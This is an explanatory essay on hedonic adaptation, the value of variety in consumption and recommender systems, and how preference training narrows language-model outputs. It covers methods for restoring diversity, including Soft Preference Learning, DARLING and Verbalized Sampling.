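The best evidence on hedonic adaptation comes from panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions over several years. *Variety is the Spice of Happiness*, a handbook chapter by Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky, summarizes some of this work. Marriage makes people happier on average, but the gain typically fades within several years. One study found that breast cancer patients had adapted completely five years after surgery. Adaptation to disability and divorce is often less complete, and in general more people have lasting drops in happiness than lasting gains.

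The most famous study of lottery winners, from 1978, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 winners with 22 people who hadn't won and found no reliable difference in happiness. But they hadn't measured the winners' happiness before the win, so they couldn't show that it rose and then fell back.

If people adapt to an AI assistant as they do to marriage, a survey in the first month will overestimate their satisfaction in the third year. Choices between two responses won't reveal the decline, because a user who has come to take the assistant for granted may value both responses less than before and still prefer the same one by the same margin.

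### Whether variety makes people happier

Sheldon and Boehm describe a theory of how people adapt to improvements in their lives. A couple who renovate their house enjoy it at first, but then they notice the new kitchen less often and start comparing the house with better ones. The theory predicts that variety slows both changes, so a hobby that keeps producing new experiences should make people happy for longer than a new sofa would.

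Their chapter reports two tests. In the first, 79 students made a change in their lives, such as joining a basketball team or paying off parking tickets. Those who said the change had added more variety were in a somewhat better mood two weeks later, after allowing for their mood at the start. But the students rated variety and mood in the same survey, and a good mood may make life seem more varied.

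The second test was a randomized experiment with 52 students, who did acts of kindness for ten weeks. Some repeated the same acts every week, while others had to vary them. Happiness rose by only 0.03 points in the varied group and fell by 0.78 points in the group that repeated. According to the chapter, students usually become less happy as a term goes on, so variety may have protected them from that decline. Repetition may also have turned a pleasant task into a chore. A third group with no task would have helped to separate the two explanations.

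By contrast, a much larger study, *Is Variety the Spice of Happiness?* (Okabe-Miyamoto, Margolis and Lyubomirsky, 2023), found that people who did a wider variety of exercises meant to raise their well-being gained less. The study examined more than 200,000 people, who were not randomly assigned to their exercises. Those who did a wider variety also tended to choose less effective exercises, which may explain part of the result. Even so, the result suggests that variety can lead people away from what works best, as it did for the listeners who switched to songs they liked less.

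Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues (2024), in *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?*, looked at how people spend money on pleasure. Their four studies covered 2,920 people, including 527 customers of a British bank who shared a year of transactions. They measured variety by Shannon entropy, a formula that ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

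where $p_i$ is the share of a person's spending on pleasure that goes to category $i$. Someone who spends it all in one category scores 0, and someone who splits it evenly between four scores about 1.39. Two participants each spent £1,229 on pleasure in a year. One scored 2.19, which is equivalent to an even split across about nine categories. The other spent a large part of the money on cable and satellite television and scored 1.33, equivalent to about four.

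People with more varied spending were slightly happier. After allowing for their finances and total spending on pleasure, the pooled correlation was 0.04 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with positive feelings, so variety accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences between people in either measure.

Two of the studies surveyed people again after five months. In Britain, people whose spending had been more varied during those months felt better at the end than their earlier answers predicted. The American study, which was larger and preregistered, found no reliable effect of this kind. Variety in the first survey did not predict happiness in the second in either country. There was some sign in America that people who were happier at the start later spent their money in more varied ways.

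In the fourth study, researchers randomly assigned people to think about purchases in either seven categories or one. Among those who recalled real purchases made for pleasure, the seven-category group rated the purchases' contribution to their happiness about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. But the researchers randomized what people thought about, not what they bought. As Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge, the answers may reflect beliefs about spending. Memory may also favour variety, as it did in the earlier music experiments.

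Entropy also ignores order. Two detective stories followed by two ghost stories get the same score as an alternating series, although Ruth values the alternating series more. Spending data of this kind can show how varied someone's spending was over a year, but not whether they took a break from something before returning to it.

In *Does variety among activities increase happiness?*, Etkin and Mogilner (2016) found across eight studies that varying activities made people happier over longer periods, such as a day, but less happy over shorter ones, such as an hour. A varied day feels stimulating, but Etkin explains in Fuqua School of Business' *Variety not Always the Spice of Life, Research Finds* that switching between very different things within a short time makes people feel less productive, even if they finish what they set out to do.

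Listeners aren't usually trying to get anything done, which may explain why variety helped in the song experiment even though the songs played without a break. Someone may want an assistant to use the same format for every answer during an hour of work on a tax return, but to tell a different kind of story each night.

### How economists put a price on variety

Economists measure the value of variety by what people would give up to have it. In a standard model, a buyer chooses among $n$ products that are equally good and cost the same. What the buyer gets from a fixed budget is then proportional to

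$$n^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $\sigma$, which must be greater than 1, measures how readily people switch products when prices change. If $\sigma$ is 3, doubling the number of products is worth as much to the buyer as having 41 per cent more money to spend on them. If the products are close substitutes and $\sigma$ is 11, it is worth only 7 per cent more.

Christian Broda and David Weinstein applied a more general version of this model to American imports in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety* (2006). They counted the same product from two countries as two varieties and estimated $\sigma$ separately for each type of product. The number of imported varieties roughly tripled between 1972 and 2001, and they estimated that the wider choice was worth about 2.6 per cent of GDP to American consumers. A conventional price index misses this gain because it compares the prices of only those products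 that were on sale in both periods.

These calculations don't show why people want the variety. If a bookshop sells equal numbers of detective stories and ghost stories, every customer may be alternating between the two, or half may read only detective stories and the other half only ghost stories. The difference hardly matters for the shop, which should stock both kinds either way. But an assistant that chooses the story has to know whether its user is tired of detective stories or never liked them.

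Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel give another reason to value new products in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018), a study of recorded music. Suppose a record label can afford to release only 10 of its 30 songs, and then costs fall and it can release them all. If the label could tell in advance which songs people would like, it would already have released the best 10, and the other 20 would add little. If it can't tell at all, there is a two-in-three chance that the best song is among the 20 it would have left out. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that this unpredictability made the growth in new music after 2000 worth many times what a conventional calculation gives.

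A reward model has much the same task as the record label. If it could rank stories accurately for every reader, an assistant would lose little by never writing the low-ranked kinds. The worse its predictions are, the more good stories the assistant will never write, and nobody will rate those stories. The benefit of trying many things is probably smaller for an assistant than for a label, because millions of people can discover and share a hit song, while a good bedtime story often reaches only the person who asked for it.

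### What personalization does to variety

Streaming services can measure variety both for one person and across the whole audience. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment in 2019 with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, an algorithm picked the podcasts based mainly on each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country.

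Personalization raised the number of podcasts people played by 29 per cent. Most people played none with or without it, so the average rose only from about 0.08 to 0.10 per person. The gain came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories they heard, measured by entropy, was 11.5 per cent lower with personalization. Because personalization had drawn in extra listeners, the listeners in the two groups were somewhat different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore separately estimated the effect on those who would have listened in either group, and again found a fall. Listeners also became less alike. The measured distance between each person's mix of categories and the average mix rose by 6 per cent.

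Sequential variety and population variety can therefore move in opposite directions, as they did on the music service. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found nearly the reverse in an earlier experiment, where recommendations maintained or increased the variety each person bought but reduced variety across the population. Holtz and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of four users who each start with a different item. If a recommender leads all four to consume items A and B, each user has more variety than before, but the group has less.

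The Spotify measure was also fairly crude. It used 13 categories, and one podcast could belong to several. Someone who played ten different true-crime podcasts could score zero, while someone who played a single podcast with four category labels would score 1.39. The experiment mainly tested what people tried first, because the shelf disappeared once a person had played or followed a podcast. Its effects shrank quickly after the two weeks, and it couldn't show what years of personalized recommendations would do.

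In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used a different method to study Netflix, where five of the six authors worked. They fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025 and used it to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one. To check the model, they ran a randomized experiment that showed people some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they actually watched.

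| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older method of personalization | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. The last column uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. An increase of 42.5 per cent is equivalent to cutting the number of equally popular titles by about 30 per cent. The Gini coefficient, another common measure, hardly changed under any of the three replacements, so the size of the effect on variety depends heavily on the measure.

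On the first measure, Netflix's current system produces more viewing and more variety than showing everyone the same hits. This fits the Spotify result for the population, but it doesn't show how varied each person's viewing is, because Zielnicki and colleagues measured variety across the whole catalogue. Viewing could be spread over thousands of titles even if one person watched only baking contests and another only war films.

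### Whether variety keeps people coming back

Streaming companies have a commercial reason to care about variety, because people with broad tastes seem to stay longer. Holtz and colleagues describe a 2020 study of Spotify's records by Ashton Anderson and colleagues, which found that users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. Zielnicki and colleagues also treat engagement and variety as strong predictors of whether customers stay.

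The link between diverse listening and keeping a subscription doesn't show that variety makes people stay. Someone who loves music may explore many genres and keep paying without any help from the recommender. Anderson and colleagues found that people who came to listen more diversely did so by moving away from the algorithm's choices. Their broader listening could therefore be a sign of growing interest in music rather than a reason to keep the subscription.

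Holtz and colleagues note that the link may not be causal, and their experiment can't show whether it is. Personalization changed both how many people listened to podcasts and how varied their listening was, so a later difference in cancellations could have come from either change. A better test would randomly assign users to get more or less variety, keep quality as equal as possible, and measure how many still subscribed a year later.

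*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, with a study of 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a free film recommender. The study grouped users by how varied their past films had been. For six weeks, some saw an extra row of broader recommendations, some also got a slider to control how broad these were, and the rest kept the usual page. Among users with narrow tastes, those with the slider logged in an average of 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 for those with the usual page. They still logged in more often during the three months after the slider was removed.

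Broader recommendations therefore seem to have brought some people back, but perhaps not because they watched more varied films. Users with the slider rated films that were no more varied, on average, than those the comparison group rated. They may have come back because they liked having more control or something new to try. The researchers also compared many outcomes and found few clear differences, so any single result could be due to chance.

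Users whose tastes were already broad had less encouraging results. Those with the slider saved 0.69 films per visit to watch later, compared with 1.03 among those with the usual page. After the experiment, those who had seen the extra row without a slider gave somewhat lower ratings than the comparison group, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. People who already find variety for themselves may not benefit when a recommender adds more.

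Even a randomized test can give the wrong answer if it is too short. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a model in which people join a service in every period and some leave. The chance that a person leaves is

$$(1-q)(1-e),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the recommendations and $e$ stands for everything else that makes the person likely to stay. In one simulation, a new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for one group and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for another. In the first period, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent, so the change looks like a success. In the long run, the service has about 3.5 per cent fewer users than before.

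This is because the second group contains the most loyal users. A small rise in their chance of leaving barely shows up in one period, but the losses add up because these users would otherwise have stayed for a long time. Satiation, which the model doesn't include, could delay the effect further. If people take months to tire of an assistant's style, a two-week test will end before that happens.

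### What logs can and cannot show

A viewing log contains one person's choices in order and with dates, which a typical preference dataset lacks. The Netflix model calculates each viewer's current preferences from everything they have watched, so the same film can have a different predicted appeal on different nights. This applies the idea of putting history into the state to two million people. Researchers could use a log to distinguish Ruth, who often switches after a detective story, from Sam, who doesn't. They could also measure how long people wait before they return to a genre, which would help to estimate how quickly satiation fades.

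But a log records what people chose, and people don't always choose what they would enjoy most. In the virtual tour study, most people avoided a repeat they would have enjoyed, so a log of their choices would make novelty look too valuable. In the reanalysed song experiment, listeners returned to songs they were tiring of, so a log would make repetition look too valuable.

People's choices also depend on what they see. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average user makes that user about three times as likely to watch it. They do not give a precise estimate of how much viewers benefit from recommendations, because the rise in viewing could have several causes. A recommendation may help someone find a film they love, or it may just save them the trouble of looking further.

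Logs also make it hard to tell whether someone minds a narrow selection. Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 MovieLens users before their experiment, and 12 of the 16 who answered felt that the system had at some point put them in a narrow box. Of the ten who said how they felt about this, six were neutral and thought that narrow recommendations could be useful in some situations. Viewing records alone would not distinguish these six from users who wanted a wider selection.

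Engagement is an even worse guide to value for an assistant than for a film service. A user who has to ask three times for a working spreadsheet formula sends more messages than one who gets it on the first try. A user who is bored with the assistant's stories may keep paying because it is good at spreadsheets, so a company that looks only at cancellations won't learn that the stories have become boring.

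Finally, a log contains no choices involving things the service never offered. If every ghost story an assistant tells opens with a storm, data on those stories cannot show how many readers would have preferred one that opens on a quiet morning. Netflix's system deliberately includes some random variation in its recommendations, and Zielnicki and colleagues used that variation to separate people's tastes from the effects of the recommendations.

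## How preference training narrows a model's responses, and how it can be changed

An assistant can open every ghost story with a storm even if one rater in five would rather read about a quiet morning. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's output concentrates on a few responses although many would be acceptable. The goal that developers set in training causes part of this collapse, and would do so even if the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly. The ratings also contribute, because raters seem to favour text that resembles what they have read before.

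### What the training goal asks for

For a single prompt, preference training changes the assistant $\pi$ to increase

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

which is the average score minus the KL penalty. To find the assistant that does best on this measure, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

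where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the first expression, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels, and what remains is

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the assistant. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best possible assistant is $\pi^*$. The goal of training is therefore to multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

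*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) combines this result with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the storm and the quiet morning start out equally likely, and 80 per cent of raters prefer the storm. The storm's score is then higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.39 points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its odds become $e^{(\log 4)/0.1}=4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the assistant opens with a storm about 99.9999 per cent of the time.

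Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the best possible assistant gives the more popular of two responses that started out equally likely:

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

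At $\beta=1$, the assistant's output matches the split in the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training would remove even the choice between two synonyms that people like about equally. This is true at the low end of their range of $\beta$, but at $\beta=0.1$ training preserves a nearly even split fairly well.

The KL penalty has been blamed for the loss of variety, but *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the same penalty prevents mode collapse. Both can be true, because the proof shows only that every response the original model could give keeps a probability above zero, and that probability could be as low as one in a million. At that probability, someone who gets a ghost story almost every night would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for a story about a quiet morning. Without the penalty, the model with the highest reward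 would never tell the quiet story, so the penalty does preserve some variety, but not much when its weight, $\beta$, is small. Raising $\beta$ preserves more variety but also keeps the model closer to the original, which undoes some of the improvement developers wanted from training.

### Why equally good answers can disappear

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what the formula implies for any two responses. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

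$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ magnifies the effect of any difference in score. If two responses were equally likely before preference training and one scores 0.1 higher, a $\beta$ of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, makes that response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

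If the scores are equal, the last term disappears and the two responses keep their starting ratio, whatever $\beta$ is. Ties are normal when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one the same reward. If the original model reaches a correct answer by one route 15 times as often as by another, the best possible trained model does too.

When a better response starts out less likely than a worse one, $\beta$ determines which is more likely after training. In one of the paper's examples, a response with a score of 1 starts out about a seventh as likely as one with a score of 0.75, and it becomes the more likely of the two only if $\beta$ is below about 0.13. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set, so more data, more computing power or a better algorithm won't prevent it.

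They also trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, giving both answers the full reward and trying a range of values of $\beta$. In all but one of the runs with ordinary training, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because under it two answers with the same reward should have kept their starting ratio.

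Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at the path that training takes. They leave out the KL penalty and suppose that training simply follows the steepest route to a higher average reward. Under idealized conditions, the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

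where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The probability appears as a multiplier because a model that produces an outcome more often also gets credit for it more often.

Suppose an assistant tells a detective story 30 per cent of the time, a ghost story 20 per cent of the time, and something unreadable the other half. Each story earns a reward of 1 and the unreadable text earns 0. The average reward is 0.5, so both kinds of story beat it by 0.5. But the push towards detective stories is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the push towards ghost stories is only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Detective stories start out 1.5 times as common as ghost stories. If we follow the equation until unreadable text makes up 1 per cent of the output, they are nearly five times as common, although nobody preferred them to ghost stories. The ratio keeps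 rising after that, but more and more slowly.

Maximizing expected reward does not have to cause collapse in real training, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. If every response earns the same reward, none beats the average, so the reward does not change the model. A KL penalty also pulls tied responses back towards their starting ratio. With a very small $\beta$, that pull may be too weak to matter before training stops, which would fit the runs that ended with only 1s or only 2s.

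### Whether raters prefer the familiar

So far the fault has been in what training does with ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the ratings themselves push towards sameness, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and one of the reasons they give for it is the mere-exposure effect that Zajonc found with invented words. Their model splits the score into two parts:

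$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+w\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $w$ is the strength of the bias. Typicality is measured by the probability that a base model (one trained only to continue text) gives to the response.

To test the idea, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $w$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

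If we put the biased score into the formula for the best assistant, the starting probability gets a larger exponent:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+w/\beta}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

If $w$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1, the exponent would be 2. An opening with a storm that started out ten times as likely as one with a quiet morning would end up a hundred times as likely, even if the two were equally good. Without the bias, it would stay ten times as likely. We can't use the measured values of 0.57 and 0.65 here, because they come from the average probability per piece of text and from HelpSteer's rating scale.

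There is good evidence for the bias, but its size is uncertain. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more typical, so some of the estimated bias could be sound judgment. The estimate also comes from ratings of helpfulness, and someone who wants a standard explanation of a tax rule may still want an unusual story.

In *What Makes an Ideal Quote?*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference for quotations. They showed 100 judges short passages, each with two possible quotations, and asked which one they would use as the author. One quotation came from an existing recommender that mainly matches quotations to the passage by meaning. The other came from the researchers' own system, which favours quotations that are hard to predict from the passage. Across 600 decisions, the judges chose the more novel quotation about 78 per cent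 of the time and the other 17 per cent, with no clear preference in the remaining 5 per cent.

In a second task, the judges chose one of three options to fill a gap in a passage. Of their choices, 67 per cent were unexpected quotations that fitted, 18 per cent were clichés that fitted, and 15 per cent were surprising quotations that didn't quite fit. A separate survey asked 964 people how novel they wanted quotations to be, from 1 (common and safe) to 5 (novel). The average was 4.4 for fiction and 2.0 for medical information.

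These results are open to some doubt because the researchers' system also uses a different method to match quotations to passages. Its choices may therefore have been better in ways besides novelty, although the researchers had checked that both options fitted. The paper also reports its numbers carelessly, and in one place gives the number of judges in the first task as 10.

Even so, a gap as large as 78 to 17 is good evidence that people can show a preference for the unexpected in a single comparison. This is consistent with the HelpSteer result, which averages over all sorts of requests, whereas the quotation study looked at expressive writing and held fit roughly constant. Judgments of single responses can therefore reflect one kind of preference for novelty, a preference for avoiding clichés.

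The judges' choices still can't record whether a particular reader has seen the quotation before. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on these choices, and the two quotations for some passage start out equally likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a split of 78 to 17 becomes odds of about four million to one. Everyone who writes a similar passage gets the same surprising quotation, and it soon becomes a cliché. Correcting typicality bias would change which response is most likely, but one response would still have nearly all the probability.

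### Changing the goal

Since the KL penalty does two jobs, Slocum and colleagues propose to separate them. The penalty can be written as

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

The first term is the entropy of the assistant's output, which is high when many responses are about equally likely. The second rewards the assistant for giving responses that the original model also finds likely, and so keeps its writing coherent. Ordinary training multiplies both by $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning, their alternative, multiplies the entropy by a separate number $\alpha$, and the best assistant becomes

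$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

If the two responses start out equally likely and raters split 80 to 20, the favourite's share of the assistant's responses depends only on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the share is 99.9999 per cent, as before. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 lowers it only to 99.9 per cent, and at 0.5 it is still 94 per cent. At 1, it is 80 per cent, the same as the favourite's share among raters.

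The usual way to get more varied output is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes each next piece of text more random. This randomness also causes errors, which accumulate over a long response. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a conventionally trained model kept using the name Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, it used other names but also produced strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the probabilities of whole responses, so a coherent story stays more likely than a garbled one.

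In tests with an open 7-billion-parameter model, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature, on all nine combinations of measures. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it solved 10 per cent more than standard preference training. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems, and in ordinary chat, response quality fell as $\alpha$ rose.

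As a possible reason for the loss of quality, the researchers note that raters in one of their datasets disagreed with each other 37 per cent of the time, and that other work attributes much of this to random error. A record of which response won each comparison doesn't show whether the 20 per cent who chose the quiet morning meant it or clicked the wrong button. An assistant that ignored them would be right to do so if they had clicked by mistake, but would otherwise be ignoring their taste.

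GX-Chen and colleagues change the scores instead of the penalty. Their method first picks out the responses whose score is above some threshold. Among these it finds the response $z$ that the original model was most likely to give, and then rescores every other good response as

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The less likely a good response was at the start, the larger its bonus. If we put $\bar r$ into the formula for the best assistant, the bonus exactly cancels the response's low starting probability, and all the good responses become equally likely. With this change, many of the runs with 1s and 2s ended in a nearly even mix. On open-ended questions, a small chat model gave up to 4.6 distinct answers per prompt, compared with about 3.9 after ordinary training and 4.0 before training. But by one measure, every trained model's answers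 were closer together in meaning than the original model's. The method also treats every response above the threshold as equally good, so an excellent story becomes no more likely than one that barely qualifies.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in a batch of samples, which removes the multiplier that makes common outcomes more common. In their analysis, outcomes then settle at frequencies proportional to their rewards. On a test grid with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one region, even with a bonus for entropy, while the corrected version found all four. With proportional frequencies, though, a storyteller whose two kinds of story earn rewards of 10 and 8 would tell the weaker kind 44 per cent of the time. The correction also requires outcomes that recur, and two stories are almost never identical, so someone has to decide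 which stories count as the same.

### Rewarding responses for being different

DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, leaves that decision to a classifier trained on human judgments of whether two responses say essentially the same thing. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The assistant writes eight responses to one prompt.
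2. The classifier compares every pair.
3. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it.
4. The method multiplies this by the response's quality score.
5. Training makes responses more likely if their product is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below.

The paper illustrates the third step with four jokes about programming, two of which make the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is two thirds, while the remaining jokes score 1. If the reward model gives the bug jokes 9 points for quality and the others 7, multiplying quality by diversity gives 6 for the bug jokes and 7 for the others. Training therefore favors the other jokes despite their lower quality scores, and the pun becomes rarer.

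Li and colleagues compared DARLING with the same training for quality alone. They counted the distinct answers each model gave to the prompts of NoveltyBench, a test of output diversity, and used other AI models to judge quality:

| Open model | Measure | Before training | Quality only | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Distinct answers per prompt | 5.3 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 8 billion parameters | Win rate on general requests | 32% | 49% | 55% |
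| 70 billion parameters | Distinct answers per prompt | 3.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | Win rate on general requests | 45% | 73% | 80% |

Quality improved here without a loss of variety, and the researchers think variety helped improve it, because a model that tries more kinds of response during training finds more good ones. One of their examples points to a drawback that the scores may miss. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and adds that they don't want to hear the whole thought process. Before training, the larger model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but adds a long justification each time despite the user's request.

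How a method measures difference strongly affects what training produces. On a scale from 0 for the cosiest story to 1 for the most frightening, two copies of each extreme have an average distance of 0.67 between pairs. Four different stories spread evenly along the scale have an average of only 0.56. Training a model to maximize average distance therefore favours the two pairs of duplicates. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, used average distance as the reward when training a model to recommend cities to travellers, and two cities dominated its answers. They had better results with a measure that treats each response as an arrow in a space of meanings and calculates the volume that the arrows span together. Duplicates add no volume, so the reward favours a wider range of cities.

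*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) solves the same problem by rewarding each response for its distance from its nearest neighbour. On the scale above, every story in the two pairs of duplicates scores zero, and every story in the even spread scores a third. The model writes one response for each of six numbered roles, which are assigned by a short instruction such as "You are role 3". Over time, it learns to give different kinds of answer in different roles.

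A reward for difference alone would encourage nonsense, so the method adds a quality gate. For each prompt, it first scores five responses from the original model and computes a threshold:

$$\text{threshold}=\text{lowest}+\alpha\,(\text{highest}-\text{average}).$$

If the five scores are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the developer sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, the threshold is 5. A new response that scores below 5 earns no reward for being different, but one that scores between 5 and the original model's average of 6 still can. A separate reward for quality discourages these below-average responses, but it levels off once a response is well above the threshold. Answers that are too long or in the wrong language are also penalized, because those are easy ways to look different.

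Trained this way, a model with 8 billion parameters named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, compared with 18 before. Its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by about 10 percentage points. For a question with one right answer, the developer can leave out the role and get the model's usual behaviour. Producing a varied set of answers takes more computation, because the model has to generate one response for each role, and then a person or program has to choose among them.

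### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also get more variety from a model without further training. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one, but a typical list of five contains different jokes. Asking for probabilities is meant to bring the list closer to the range of jokes in the text the model first learned from.

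The researchers measured diversity on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged it over several commercial and open models:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| "Another one" in the same conversation | 15 | 26 | 58 |
| A list of five | 18 | 30 | 59 |
| Five with probabilities | 22 | 35 | 63 |

People who compared pairs of responses also rated them as more different when the model had given probabilities. For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, average dissimilarity was 1.8 for single requests, 2.9 for lists and 3.0 for lists with probabilities.

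Asking for probabilities seems to help on some tasks but not others. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many different answers to simple questions as they could give. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the answers when asked for a plain list and 87 per cent when asked for probabilities too. A smaller Llama model did about equally well both ways. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the basic version of the method also made the writing somewhat worse, especially with smaller models, but a version that first asks the model to think step by step improved the writing with larger ones.

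A list works well because the earlier jokes are in the model's context when it writes the next one, but that context ends with the conversation. If Ruth asks for seven stories on Sunday, one for each night of the week, they will probably all be different. If she asks for seven more the following Sunday in a new conversation, the model may well give her much the same list.

### How much variety, and for whom

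Each training method requires the developer to choose how much variety to reward or how good a response must be to earn the reward. Chen and colleagues use a number to set the trade-off between quality and diversity, and both *Forty Shades of Blue* and GX-Chen and colleagues use a quality threshold. Comparisons of single responses don't provide these numbers.

Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha$ at 1 matches the proportions of a model's responses to the split among raters. This is reasonable if the goal is to show people the range of opinion or to keep a culture varied, but it is a poor way to give each person what they want. Suppose 80 of every 100 users always want an opening with a storm and 20 always want one with a quiet morning. An assistant that always opens with a storm pleases 80 of them. One that opens with a storm 80 per cent of the time, without knowing who is asking, pleases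 an average of 64 in the first group and 4 in the second, or 68 in all.

Developers can also train a model to match the variety in human examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models to imitate people's answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human answers did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than the human solutions and others with less, and training moved both groups towards the human level. Narrow output is therefore not built into language models, and developers can remove much of it if they have suitable examples. But these examples capture only population variety, so a model could match them perfectly and still give one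 reader too little or too much variety over a month.

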